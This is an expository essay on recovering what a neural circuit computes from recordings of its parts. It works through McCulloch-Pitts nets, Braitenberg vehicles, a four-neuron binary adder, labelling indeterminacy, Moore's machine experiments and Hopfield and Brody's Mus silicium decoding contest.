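# The decoding problem: recovering what a neural circuit computes from recordings of its parts

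## What it means to decode a circuit

A neural circuit is a group of connected cells, or of artificial elements modelled on cells, that turns inputs into outputs. The decoding problem is to find which operation a circuit performs from recordings of its individual parts. An operation is the rule that relates the circuit's inputs, stored state and outputs, described in terms of what those signals represent, such as "adds two numbers" or "steers away from the nearer wall". Neuroscientists face this problem because they can measure cells but have no design document for the circuit. People who study artificial neural networks face it too, because training sets the connection strengths and no programmer writes down what the trained network does.

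The units of a circuit are its elements, whether neurons, transistors or artificial neurons. The record is their measured activity over time, like a table with a row for each unit and a column for each moment. The wiring diagram lists which unit connects to which; biologists call it a connectome and chip engineers call it a netlist. Much of the difficulty of decoding arises because the record contains entries such as "unit 7 was active at step 12", while the answer consists of operations such as "carry the one", which the record does not label.

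In neuroscience, "neural decoding" already has another meaning, which is fitting a statistical model to predict the stimulus from spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send one another. Accurate predictions are evidence that the spikes carry information about the stimulus, but they don't show whether or how the circuit uses that information.

In *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, Marom, Meir, Braun and colleagues (2009) decoded which side an obstacle was on from a feature of neural activity that their robot didn't use to steer. The Lego robot had two ultrasonic sensors, whose readings triggered electrical stimulation at one of two sites in a dish of living cortical neurons. A program turned the neurons' response into a steering command, using only the order in which eight of the neurons fired their first spike. The robot drove for 1,500 seconds and avoided the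 obstacles. The researchers then played the part of a physiologist who hypothesized that the network's overall firing rate encoded the side of the obstacle. They discarded the neurons' identities, counted all spikes in 5-millisecond bins over 100 milliseconds, and trained a classifier on 80% of the data. On the rest, it picked the correct side with an accuracy of about 0.9.

The steering program never used the firing rate, so the conclusion this result invites is false, even though the result is good by the field's usual standards. Marom and colleagues knew this because they had the ground truth, the independently known correct account of the system, which nobody has for a brain. The example is a little contrived, since the "design" was in a program outside the dish and the neurons' activity did contain both signals. But it shows the gap between the two meanings of decoding, because activity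 can contain a signal that the system doesn't use. Scrambling the order of the first spikes without changing the total counts would have made the steering fail, revealing a dependence on order that a better classifier would not have found.

### From a net to a formula, and back

In one setting, the problem of going from a circuit to an exact statement of its behaviour has been solved since 1943. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) reduces the neuron to a few assumptions. A neuron either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses (the junctions through which other neurons drive it) are active together, unless an inhibitory synapse is also active. The only significant delay is at the synapse, so time advances in steps, and the wiring never changes. The model's modern descendant, the threshold unit, fires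 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed value. Its inhibition is graded (a negative weight) rather than absolute. McCulloch and Pitts proved that the two kinds of inhibition are interchangeable if the net and its delay are allowed to differ.

They posed two problems, which were to calculate the behaviour of any given net and to find a net that behaves in a specified way, when one exists. In a net without loops, you can calculate the behaviour by writing a logical formula for each neuron that specifies which combinations of inputs, one step earlier, make it fire. You then substitute the formulas into one another until only the sensory neurons remain. To build a loop-free net with a specified behaviour, you connect small nets that compute "and", "or", "and not" and "one step earlier". The formulas that some loop-free net can realise are those that are false when all their elementary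 statements are false, which means that no neuron fires unless something drives it.

Their worked example is an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a feeling of heat, and one that stays longer produces cold. Let neuron 1 be a heat receptor, neuron 2 a cold receptor, and neurons 3 and 4 the cells whose firing goes with feeling heat and cold. Writing N₂(t) for "neuron 2 fires at time t", the specification is

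N₃(t) ≡ N₁(t−1) ∨ [N₂(t−3) ∧ ¬N₂(t−2)]

N₄(t) ≡ N₂(t−2) ∧ N₂(t−1)

where ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". The cold cell fires after two consecutive steps of cold. The heat cell fires after heat, or after a step of cold followed by a step without it. The net that realises this needs two extra relay neurons, a and b. Working it through for a touch of one step and a touch of two gives the following record, with the heat receptor silent throughout.

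| Neuron | Fires at (one-step touch) | Fires at (two-step touch) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, cold receptor | 0 | 0, 1 |
| a, relay | 1 | 1, 2 |
| b, relay | 2 | 3 |
| 3, heat sensation | 3 | 4 |
| 4, cold sensation | never | 2 |

McCulloch and Pitts describe the longer touch as producing only cold, but the last entry for neuron 3 shows that their formula makes the heat cell fire once at step 4, after the object has gone. The slip is harmless in a toy example, but it suggests that someone can have the exact formula for a six-neuron net without knowing what the net does.

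One reason the decoding problem remains open is that both of the 1943 problems start with something the decoder lacks, either a complete net or a complete specification. Pitts had earlier posed a third problem that seems closer to decoding. *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* (Piccinini, 2004) traces this "inverse network problem" to his work before he met McCulloch: given a pattern of activity over time, construct a network that produces it, where possible. Any network with the right pattern solves that problem, whereas a decoder wants the one that is actually in the animal. Behaviour doesn't identify that network either. McCulloch and Pitts point out that indefinitely many nets with different layouts realise any given formula, and that inference from a sample of behaviour to a net "is not unique". Biologists now use the word degeneracy for the production of the same behaviour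 by circuits that differ in structure or parameters. Even when the wiring is known, a decoder can't always work back from a neuron's firing to its cause. If neuron 3 fires, the skin may have touched something hot or, briefly, something cold.

A faithful translation into logic can also be too long to be useful. For example, a neuron with twenty excitatory synapses might fire whenever at least ten are active. "At least ten of twenty" describes this rule well, but a list of sufficient combinations, in the style of the 1943 formulas, has 184,756 terms even after every redundant one is removed. The theorem provides no method for finding the shorter description.

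Loops make this worse, because activity can circulate and the present can depend on events arbitrarily far back. Piccinini calls the treatment of loops in the 1943 paper obscure and partly mistaken. The mathematician Stephen Kleene later redid it and proved that such nets are equivalent to finite-state machines, devices with a limited number of internal states whose next state and output depend only on the present state and input. Piccinini also shows that McCulloch and Pitts did not prove their nets as powerful as any computer, as is often claimed; they said this only of nets with an external tape added, and gave no proof. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) gives the construction for a broader class of circuits, treating every possible combination of unit values as one state. For n on-off units that makes 2ⁿ states,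 which is 16 for four units and more than a billion for thirty. An exact description of any such circuit therefore exists, but for thirty units it is a table too long for anyone to read.

### Uphill analysis

The Italian neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg summed up the imbalance between building and decoding as the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". He drew it from the thought experiments about small wheeled machines in his book *Vehicles* (1984). The web page *Braitenberg Vehicles*, which introduces a simulator of the machines, explains the law to mean that guessing internal structure from observed behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that produces the behaviour.

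The second vehicle in Braitenberg's book shows why. It has a sensor and a motor on each side, and a stronger signal makes a motor turn faster. If each sensor is connected to the motor on its own side, a lamp to the left makes the left wheel speed up, and the vehicle turns right, away from the light, slowing down as the light fades. If the two wires are crossed, the vehicle turns toward the lamp and speeds up until it hits it. Braitenberg remarks that an onlooker would call the first machine a coward and the second aggressive. An onlooker trying to explain these characters might well look for a representation of threat and a store of motives, but the machines differ only in which sensor is wired to which motor. Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes Braitenberg's remark that "when we analyze a mechanism we tend to over estimate its complexity."

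This is a law only in the loose sense, because Braitenberg argued for it by example. Shalizi, reviewing the book, finds an illustration of it at every step. The law also concerns an observer outside the machine, and analysis may be easier for one who can open it and record from its parts. But in one case, recording from the parts still led to the wrong principle. Marom and colleagues built the robot with the cultured neurons as a physical version of this same second vehicle, and their imaginary physiologist misread it from the recorded spikes.

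### What would count as success

The easiest test to state is that a person has decoded a circuit if they can simulate it and so predict its behaviour. Gurushankar and Grover treat this as the simplest notion of reverse engineering and give the example of cochlear and retinal implants, which attempt to reproduce the input-output behaviour of damaged tissue. An implant may succeed at that without its makers understanding how the tissue worked. Simulating every unit separately does not guarantee understanding either. Gurushankar and Grover cite an observation by Gao and Ganguli that anyone can simulate every unit of an artificial neural network, yet most researchers would agree that they do not understand it.

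A more practical test of decoding is whether it lets someone repair the circuit. *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) imagines biologists applying their usual methods to a broken transistor radio. In the retelling by Brown (2014), *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an engineer traces the components and draws the circuit diagram, while a biologist collects a hundred radios, snips one transistor out of each, and reports that the radios buzz to a statistically significant degree. Snipping out the transistor is a lesion, the removal or disabling of a unit to see what changes (called ablation in research on artificial networks). The lesion shows that the radio needs that transistor to sound normal, but not what the transistor is for.

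For Brown, an engineer who has the finished diagram has understood the radio. That seems to overstate what a diagram provides. A radio engineer can use one because they already know what an amplifier looks like on paper, and the decoding problem is hard precisely where nobody has that kind of knowledge. A successful repair may also be weak evidence that the fixer knows how the thing works. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, replied to Lazebnik that genome editors can alter living things to order without any deep understanding of them.

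The cognitive scientist David Marr proposed that a full account of a system has three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is how it represents information and the steps it follows, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. For the heat-illusion net, the computational level is to report cold if the cold lasts and warmth if it stops at once. The algorithm is to hold the receptor's last signal for one step and compare it with the present one. The implementation is six threshold cells, one with an inhibitory input. Records and wiring diagrams belong to the implementation level, and decoding means inferring the other two levels from them. Gurushankar and Grover find Marr's scheme useful but too vague for measurement, because it gives no way to tell whether a proposed algorithm is the right one or only happens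 to fit the data.

Their own proposal turns repair into a formal test. A circuit is a network of nodes, each of which holds a symbol and updates it at every step by a fixed function of the symbols reaching it. The network and its functions together make up the "source code". The investigator is given all of the source code and a list of target behaviours, grouped into sets so that reaching any behaviour in a set counts as success. One intervention changes the function at one node at one moment. The investigator must write a program of at most M bits that takes a target set and returns the smallest collection of interventions, up to a limit L, that moves the circuit's behaviour into the set, or reports that none exists. The program may test at most Q collections on the circuit. The limit on M rules out a giant table of every intervention and its effect, and requiring the smallest collection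 rules out replacing the whole circuit with another one that does the job.

One example comes from communication networks. Two bits, a and b, must both reach two destinations over links that carry one bit each. Each destination receives one of the bits directly, and a shared middle link carries their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Each destination can recover its missing bit from the XOR and the bit it already has. Intervening on the top link changes only what the first destination receives, intervening on the bottom link changes only what the second receives, and intervening on the middle link changes what both receive. Someone who knows what the middle link is for can immediately tell which link to intervene on for each of these effects.

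But a three-line lookup table can do the same, and it passes the test if the list has only three targets. How strict the definition is therefore depends on how many targets the list contains and how varied they are. With a long and varied list and a small M, passing requires something much closer to understanding, because a short program can then succeed only by exploiting the way the circuit is organised.

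A second example, a toy version of the brain's reward network, shows what the definition adds to ordinary neuroscientific description. One population of cells raises the signal going to two other brain areas, and another population lowers it. The goal is to turn both signals into the same scaled-down copy of the first population's output. If both areas receive the difference between the two populations' outputs, a single intervention upstream of the second population is enough, but if one area receives the ratio instead, the same goal can require two interventions. Describing one population as excitatory and the other as inhibitory is accurate in both cases, but it isn't enough to determine how many implants a surgeon should use.

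### What the investigator gets to know

Gurushankar and Grover admit that it is optimistic to assume access to the source code. In real cases of the decoding problem, less information is available, and the missing information varies from case to case.

Braitenberg's onlooker knows the inputs, or at least can see where the lamp is, but knows little else. Knowing the inputs still helps a lot. Someone who knows that neuron 2 responds to cold already has some of the terms needed to describe what the circuit computes, whereas someone recording deep inside a brain may not know which feature of the world to compare the spikes with. McCulloch and Pitts's first problem requires the wiring, which anatomists can now map for some small animals. But a wiring diagram does not show what a cell does with the signals it receives. That depends on each unit's rule, which in a net of threshold units consists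 of a threshold and some weights. Gurushankar and Grover note that nobody knows the rule for the units in the reward network.

Recordings differ in how much of a circuit's activity they capture. Marom and colleagues recorded about sixty neurons out of a large culture. An investigator can log every unit of a simulated chip or an artificial network at every step, but even that log covers only the situations that came up during the recording. An hour of recording from thirty on-off units, at one step per millisecond, captures at most 3.6 million of the roughly one billion states that the units could in principle take. Intervening partly makes up for this, since the investigator can push the circuit into states it would not otherwise have entered. Interventions in animals are usually crude lesions or stimulation, whereas in an artificial network the investigator can set any unit to any value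 and run the input again.

A circuit may be hard to decode even when its inputs and wiring are fully known. An adder made of four model neurons suggests this, as does the well-known attempt to study a microprocessor with the methods of neuroscience. In *Should neurons be interpretable?*, Dechter (2012) asks whether there has to be a description of single neurons that makes sense at the level of thought, since nobody expects to learn how a computer works by watching its bits flip. He offers a tentative reason why brains might be easier to interpret than computers. Programmers change a computer's behaviour by writing whole programs, so a single bit need not mean anything. If the brain changes its own behaviour through small local adjustments to individual neurons, and each adjustment makes sense on its own, then individual neurons may have a meaning to find. If this guess is right, how readable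 a circuit is would depend on how it came to be the way it is, and neither the recordings nor the wiring diagram contain that history.

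## An adder made of four model neurons

When you add two numbers on paper, you work from right to left. In each column you add the two digits and anything carried from the column before, write down the last digit of the total and carry the rest. In binary notation, where every digit is 0 or 1, a column can only total 0, 1, 2 or 3. You write 1 if the total is odd, and you carry 1 if the total is at least 2.

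Four model neurons are enough to add two binary numbers. The mathematician John von Neumann drew such a circuit in his *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), the design for an early electronic computer. He meant to build the machine from vacuum tubes, but he wanted to settle its logic before dealing with the radio engineering, so he used idealised elements based on McCulloch and Pitts's neurons. A pulse stands for the digit 1, and the absence of a pulse stands for 0. A number about thirty digits long travels along a single line, one digit per time step. Sending all thirty digits at once on separate lines would be faster, but von Neumann preferred to use fewer elements.

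The version below differs from his design only in that inhibition subtracts from a unit's total instead of vetoing its firing. The two input lines, x and y, each deliver the digits of one number, lowest digit first. Units A, B and C each receive x, y and the carry. A fires when these add up to at least 1, B when they reach at least 2, and C when they reach 3. The carry is B's output from the previous step. The fourth unit, S, produces the digits of the sum and fires when A − B + C is at least 1.

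A column total of 1 activates A, a total of 2 activates A and B, and a total of 3 activates A, B and C. For totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3, A − B + C is therefore 0, 1, 0 and 1, which is the digit to write in that column. The table shows the circuit adding 6 (0110 in binary) and 3 (0011).

| Signal | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (6) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y (3) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
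| carry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the lowest digit first, S's row of 1, 0, 0, 1 is 1 + 8, or 9.

Unlike a raw log, the table lines up each unit's activity with the digits that caused it. Each unit takes one step to respond, so A, B and C fire one step after the digits arrive, and S fires one step after that. If the first digits arrive at step 0, the sum comes out at steps 2 to 5. Von Neumann's adder has the same delay. The feedback needs no adjustment, because B's output takes exactly one step to return and so arrives with the next pair of digits.

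Von Neumann's vetoes complicate the wiring slightly. When a column totals 3, A, B and C are all active and the sum digit should be 1, but a veto from B would silence S whatever C did. C's signal therefore has to reach the output line by a route that B cannot block. Von Neumann mentions that this network uses elements with a double delay, so presumably his threshold-3 element feeds the output line directly, with a delay of two steps.

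### The record without the rule

Suppose a stranger gets a long log of the two inputs and four units but doesn't know that the circuit adds. To make the task easier, suppose also that the stranger knows which rows are the inputs, and that the digits on x and y are as random as coin tosses, so nothing in the input is misleading. The carry is then also 1 half the time, and the eight combinations of x, y and carry are equally common.

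The stranger first has to find the delays. The correlation between S and B is −0.25 when they are compared at the same moment, and −0.5 when the rows are shifted to correct for the delays. Finding the delays is easy with six rows and one fixed delay per unit, but much harder in tissue where delays differ from cell to cell.

With the rows aligned, S has zero correlation with x, y or the carry. S is active when an odd number of the three are 1, and whatever the value of x, the other two are as likely to make the total odd as even. Knowing two of the three doesn't help predict S either. On its own, S's row is statistically identical to a series of coin tosses. A physiologist would probably plot tuning curves, which show each unit's average activity against one feature of the input. B's curve for x would be clear, because B is active in three quarters of the steps where x is 1 and one quarter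 of those where x is 0. S's would be flat at one half. S is the unit that gives the answer, but the physiologist would naturally conclude from these curves that B processes x and S has nothing to do with it.

The stranger can also compare S with the other units, and remove the units one at a time.

| Unit | Share of steps active | Correlation with S | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/8 | 0.38 | S never fires |
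| B | 1/2 | −0.5 | S fires whenever x or y is 1 |
| C | 1/8 | 0.38 | S is wrong in one step in eight |

These facts about the adder are all correct, but the lesions are easy to misread. A only detects that a column is not empty, but losing it silences S completely, so A can look like the most important unit, perhaps the one that calculates the sum. B both produces the carry and inhibits S, so losing it leaves a circuit that computes "x or y", in which 6 + 3 gives 7. Saying that B converts OR into something else is true in a sense, but it leaves out carrying.

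Whether C seems marginal or essential in a lesion experiment depends on whether the experimenter scores single steps or complete numbers. Lesioning C doesn't affect 6 + 3, because C is silent throughout that sum, and the smallest sum it spoils is 3 + 3, which comes out as 4. But one wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong, so if the inputs are random thirty-digit numbers, about 94% of the sums are wrong. An experimenter who doesn't know that the circuit handles numbers has no reason to score complete numbers.

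The two-input version of S's rule is XOR. Lynn (2025), in *Simple low-dimensional computations explain variability in neuronal activity*, uses it as the textbook case of a computation that depends on combinations of inputs. The output's dependence on each input alone explains almost everything the inputs can explain for AND and OR, but nothing for XOR. Lynn then measured how closely real neurons resemble XOR. He fitted each neuron with the most random model that reproduces its dependence on each input alone, and proved that this model is a smooth version of the threshold unit.

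In a recording of 1,485 neurons from the mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory and location, the model needed 214 inputs for the median neuron and explained over 90% of the variability in its firing. It also predicted 99.85% of the neurons' correlations with pairs of inputs, although Lynn had not fitted it to those correlations. It explained 91% of the variability in the mouse visual cortex. In the worm *C. elegans*, it explained 62%, using only five inputs for the median neuron.

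This is partly good news for decoders, because it suggests that few neurons behave as S does toward x, y and the carry. But S also follows a simple rule in terms of the other three units. It equals A − B + C in every step, and an ordinary linear regression on those units finds the coefficients exactly. All four units are threshold units, and the odd-total rule appears only when you trace the signals back one more stage, to the digits. So Lynn's finding about individual neurons is compatible with circuits that compute things no single-input measurement would detect.

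Inferring a neuron's inputs from recordings can also get the direction of a connection wrong. Recordings of this size rarely come with a map of the synapses, so Lynn chose each neuron's inputs by how well they predicted its activity. In the adder's aligned record, B = A + C − S holds just as exactly as S = A − B + C, so a search for good predictors could well make S an input to B, when in fact B is an input to S. The one-step delay between the two units shows the true direction, but a recording with coarse time bins would lose that delay.

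A stranger can still solve the circuit by tabulating S's value for each combination of x, y and B's previous output. The table has only eight rows, and anyone who has seen binary addition will probably recognise them. (Automatic methods have since recovered an adder from a trained network.) The hard part is knowing to use these three columns, with B's shifted by one step, when S's correlations with them don't suggest it.

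### Counting the rules that fit

The stranger may not have random inputs. The record of 6 + 3 contains only four of the eight combinations of x, y and carry. A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to every combination of on-off inputs. Three inputs have eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. The record fixes the value of S for four combinations and leaves the other four open, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit it perfectly.

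The sixteen include the odd-total rule and "the opposite of x", because x's row is 0, 1, 1, 0 and S's is 1, 0, 0, 1. B's row is identical to x's, A is always on, and C is always off. Someone who chose the simplest account of this record alone would be wrong about all four units, concluding that B copies x, S inverts B, and A and C take no part in the processing.

More data would fix this particular mistake. After a hundred steps of random digits, all eight combinations will almost certainly have occurred, and only one function will remain. But the amount of data needed grows very fast with the number of inputs. For n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations and 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions. That makes 65,536 functions for four inputs and more than four billion for five. For twenty, the number of functions has 315,653 digits. Lynn puts the number of inputs to a neuron at tens in *C. elegans*, hundreds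 to thousands in the fruit fly, and thousands to tens of thousands in mice, monkeys and humans, which is too many for anyone ever to fill in the table by observation.

In practice the analyst has to assume that the rule belongs to a smaller family, usually the functions that a single threshold unit can compute. For three inputs, these are 104 of the 256 possible functions, and the odd-total rule is not among them. An analyst with complete data who makes this assumption will therefore find that no single unit can compute S directly from the digits, and will have to look for units in between. With only the 6 + 3 record, however, the assumption doesn't rule out "the opposite of x", because a single threshold unit can compute it.

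A long record also contains far less information than its size suggests. Recording two inputs and four units for 1,000 steps produces 6,000 bits. Of these, 2,000 are random input digits, and someone who knows the rule and the starting state can calculate the other 4,000 from them. The rule takes only about 50 bits to write down, with 32 for four tables of eight entries and about 17 to specify which three of the six signals each unit receives. The same rule would be enough to calculate four million of the bits in a million-step recording.

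Compressing the adder's recordings into the shortest description from which they can be rebuilt would replace thousands of observations with the exact wiring and unit rules, but would not identify the computation as addition. Including the statement "this circuit adds" would not shorten the description, because the statement predicts no activity that the unit rules don't already predict. It is useful only to someone who knows what addition is, and who can then predict the result for 6 and 3 without the four tables.

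### What an exact simulation leaves open

Suppose the stranger now receives the wiring diagram and all four unit rules. They can simulate the circuit exactly, for any input and any length of time. In Gurushankar and Grover's terms, they have the source code. But nobody has told them that the pulses are digits, what order the digits come in, or what kind of number they form.

The record of 6 + 3 can be read in several ways. Someone who reads the highest digit first sees 6 and 12 go in and 9 come out, which isn't any familiar operation. With the lowest digit first, it is 6 + 3 = 9. If the numbers are fractions with the binary point after the highest digit, the same pulses mean 0.75 + 0.375 = 1.125. Under the convention that von Neumann used for negative numbers, a 1 in the highest position marks a number as negative, and S's output stands for −7. In this circuit, 9 and −7 have the same four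 digits because they differ by 16 and the circuit drops everything from the sixteens upward.

Von Neumann used this freedom. He pointed out that the same adder works for signed numbers and for any position of the binary point. To subtract, he flipped every binary digit of the number being subtracted and sent one extra pulse into the adder with the lowest digit. For 6 − 3, flipping the digits of 3 (0011) gives 12 (1100), so the adder receives 6, 12 and the extra 1. These add up to 19, and dropping 16 leaves 3. The four units do the same thing as before, so whether they are adding or subtracting depends on what happens to one of the numbers before it reaches them.

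An even more basic convention is which physical state counts as 1. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) describe a gate, a small circuit whose output depends only on its present inputs. Its voltages are either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
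|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND if high voltage stands for 1, and OR if low voltage does. The voltages are the same in both cases, so no measurement of the gate alone could favour one description over the other. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave a similar example in about 1950.

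Fresco and colleagues call the table of physical inputs and outputs a grounding function, and an assignment of symbols to the physical values a labelling. They hold that when two labellings of one grounding function give logically different functions, there may be no fact about which one the system computes. But they treat the grounding function itself as a testable scientific hypothesis about the system, because someone who could choose it at will would end up claiming that every physical system computes everything.

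Some functions, called self-dual, stay the same when 0 and 1 are exchanged throughout their tables. NOT is self-dual, and so are both of the adder's rules, for the sum digit and for the carry. You can check this on the record of 6 + 3. With every 0 and 1 exchanged, the inputs become 9 and 12, and the carry that was 0 at the start becomes 1. These add up to 22, and dropping 16 leaves 6, which is what S's row becomes after the exchange. The circuit is still an adder, but the descriptions of two of its parts change. A goes from "at least one" to "all three", and C goes from "all three" to "at least one".

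This depends on every line using the same convention. Nothing guarantees that in a nervous system, where a pause in one cell's firing may affect its target as much as a burst from another. If the next stage treated S's silence as 1 while x and y kept the original convention, the circuit would compute −(x + y) − 1 instead of x + y.

Shagrir, Sprevak and Bishop would all settle the matter by what the signals represent, so if high voltage represents "true" in the system that the gate belongs to, the gate computes AND. Fresco and colleagues object that this relies on a theory of representation, and that philosophers have not agreed on one. The approach is also circular for decoding, since what the signals represent is a large part of what a decoder is meant to recover.

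Dewhurst takes the opposite approach and identifies the computation with the physical facts, including the particular voltages. This removes the ambiguity but has serious drawbacks. An electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would compute different functions, and so would two electrical gates that work at 0 to 10 volts and at 50 to 100 volts. Some gates that engineers call AND would also compute the same function as others that they call OR. A defender might accept this last consequence, because two such gates can be physically identical. The first two are harder to accept, because much of the point of talking about computation is that different machines can perform the same one.

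An investigator could also report only what the evidence supports, that the gate computes AND or OR. Fresco and colleagues reject this because it would end the investigation too early. They recommend also examining neighbouring structures for features that rule out one of the candidates, and their case study is a neuron involved in the locust's escape behaviour. They don't regard the indeterminacy as a defect. They speculate that a brain with limited resources could put one circuit to several uses, with different neighbours exploiting different labellings.

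The physicist Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, draws a much stronger conclusion. He argues that a computer cannot have an unambiguous thought even about a number. In his view, what it computes is our convention, which seems objective only because we anchor it in the user interface, and other conventions give other, equally valid computations. This may be right about a computer in isolation, but the interface seems to deserve more weight than Stoica gives it. It is a physical object, and an investigator can follow the wires to it. In an animal, the signals end at muscles and glands, and whether a muscle contracts is not a matter of convention. If the locust jumps when the gate's output goes high, and the output goes high only when two warning signals are both high, then "jump if both warnings are present" and "stay if either warning is absent" predict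 the same jumps and differ only in emphasis.

The choice between AND and OR therefore makes little difference for repair, because all the labellings predict the same effect for every lesion or stimulation. It does matter for saying what the circuit is for, and the adder suggests that the evidence needed to choose often lies outside the circuit, in whatever supplies x and y and whatever uses S.

### Experiments on a sealed box

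A decoder who sees only the inputs and outputs has a harder task. In "Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines" (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore worked out much of what such a decoder can do. Moore studied finite-state machines, but his results also apply to neural nets because Kleene proved the two equivalent. The book chapter *Minsky's neural automata* describes how Marvin Minsky built switches, counters and simple arithmetic circuits from McCulloch and Pitts's neurons, then showed how to construct a net for any finite-state machine.

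In Moore's machines, the output depends only on the present state, and each input moves the machine to its next state. Ignoring the extra step that S needs to respond, the adder is such a machine with four states, one for each column total from 0 to 3. The output is 1 in the states for odd totals. The experimenter can choose the inputs and watch the outputs but cannot look inside the machine.

Moore proved that an experimenter with a complete description of a machine may still be unable to discover which state it started in. The following four-state machine shows why.

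| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the box shows output 0, so that it is in state 1, 2 or 3. Input 0 sends both state 1 and state 3 to state 4, and after that no experiment can reveal which of the two the box was in. Input 1 likewise sends both state 1 and state 2 to state 3. For any two of the states, some input distinguishes them, but the first input always destroys one of the distinctions the experimenter needs. Moore compared this to the uncertainty principle in physics. A second copy of the box in the same starting state solves the problem, which is one reason it helps to be able to reset a system and run it again.

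The adder's starting state is easier to determine. Its current output shows whether the last total was odd or even, and sending in 0 and 0 makes the next output equal to the stored carry. The two outputs together identify the starting state, although the test also clears the carry.

If the states of a known machine are all distinguishable, it is always possible to find out which one the machine has ended up in. Moore showed that n(n − 1)/2 steps are enough for a machine with n states, which is 6 steps for the four-state adder. For thirty on-off units whose roughly one billion combinations were all distinguishable states, the formula gives about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ steps, or 18 million years at one step per millisecond. Many machines need far fewer steps, but Anatoly Karatsuba soon proved that the worst ones come very close to this upper limit.

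The decoder's problem is usually even harder, because the machine is unknown. Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out one machine from all possible ones, because some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a further test. After 1,000 correct steps, for example, the box might be an adder or a device that adds for 1,000 steps and then subtracts. The second device needs extra states to count the steps, so the experimenter can exclude it by assuming a limit on the number of states. With such a limit, and if the machine can get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment does identify its behaviour. The experiment may have to be extremely long, because a machine can work like a combination lock and do something new only after one particular sequence of inputs. Later proofs of hardness build on cases like this.

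Even then, the experimenter identifies only the smallest machine with the observed behaviour. For the adder, this is a set of four states with rules for moving between them, and it doesn't include A, B, C or their connections. Von Neumann's circuit, in which B vetoes, and the one in which B subtracts give the same sums after the same two-step delay, so the experimenter couldn't tell which is in the box, whatever digits they put on x and y.

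## The sand mouse: a simulated brain published as a puzzle

A table of eight rows is enough to decode the four-unit adder, but nobody could fill in such a table for a circuit of several hundred cells. In September 2000, John Hopfield of Princeton University and Carlos Brody of New York University set out to test whether people could decode a circuit of that size by reasoning from ordinary laboratory data. They had simulated a circuit of 660 neurons that recognised the spoken word "one". They named the simulation *Mus silicium*, or sand mouse, and offered prizes to anyone who could explain how it worked.

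*What is a moment?* (Hopfield and Brody, 2000) describes the simulation as if it were a real animal and reports only what experimenters could have measured. The paper is about how a brain combines events spread over about half a second. By the time someone finishes saying "one", the start of the word has gone, so the circuit must keep some trace of which sounds occurred and when. Hopfield and Brody acknowledged that commercial speech recognition was already far better than the mouse, but they wanted to know how simple neurons could recognize words at all.

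### What the entrants received

The entrants knew from the start what the circuit did. One output cell fired a burst of 4 to 8 spikes near the end of the word "one", whether the speaker was fast or slow, and even when a loud tone played over the word. It fired little or not at all for "three" or for "one" played backwards, though similar words such as "wonder" occasionally set it off. Hopfield and Brody had set the connections using a single recording of the word. When they tested the cell on the ten digits spoken by eight people, it was highly selective for "one" with five of them.

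Hopfield and Brody next described the anatomy, in which sound reached an area A that sent its output to an area W. Area W had 325 excitatory cells, called α, and 325 inhibitory cells, called β, and each of these made about 75 to 200 connections with the others. Above them were ten output cells, called γ, one for the word "one" and nine for patterns that they had generated at random. Each γ cell received input from 30 to 80 cells of each type and sent nothing back.

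In the recordings, area A cells responded when sound in a narrow band of frequencies started, peaked or stopped. A given cell began firing at the same rate whatever sound triggered it, then slowed down over a period of 0.3 to 1.1 seconds that depended on the cell. The α and β cells behaved almost exactly like the area A cells that drove them. Experiments on slices of the imaginary brain showed that all the cells in area W were "integrate-and-fire" neurons, which add up incoming current, gradually leak it away, and fire and reset when the total reaches a threshold.

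Entrants could also upload sounds to a website and download the resulting spikes as a single electrode would have recorded them. A single electrode records one cell at a time, so these recordings would not directly show which cells fired together.

Hopfield and Brody withheld the principle behind the design, the method for setting the connections, the exact wiring and the literature that had given them the idea. In Marr's terms, the entrants knew the computational level and much of the implementation, and had to find the algorithm. They knew more than the stranger with the adder, who didn't know that the circuit added.

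Bioprocess Online's *Meet Mus silicium* (2000) gives the rules of the contest. One part was for essays explaining how to deduce the network's workings from the data, and the other was for networks of similar size that could do the same task. Entries for both were due on 1 December. Hopfield and Brody were the judges, and Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the Palm Pilot, paid for the prizes. In each part, the winner would get $500 and the runner-up $200, plus a handheld computer each. The reporter Sandra Blakeslee wrote that Hopfield had dared Brody to solve the puzzle that spring, and that Brody had managed it despite doubting that he had enough information.

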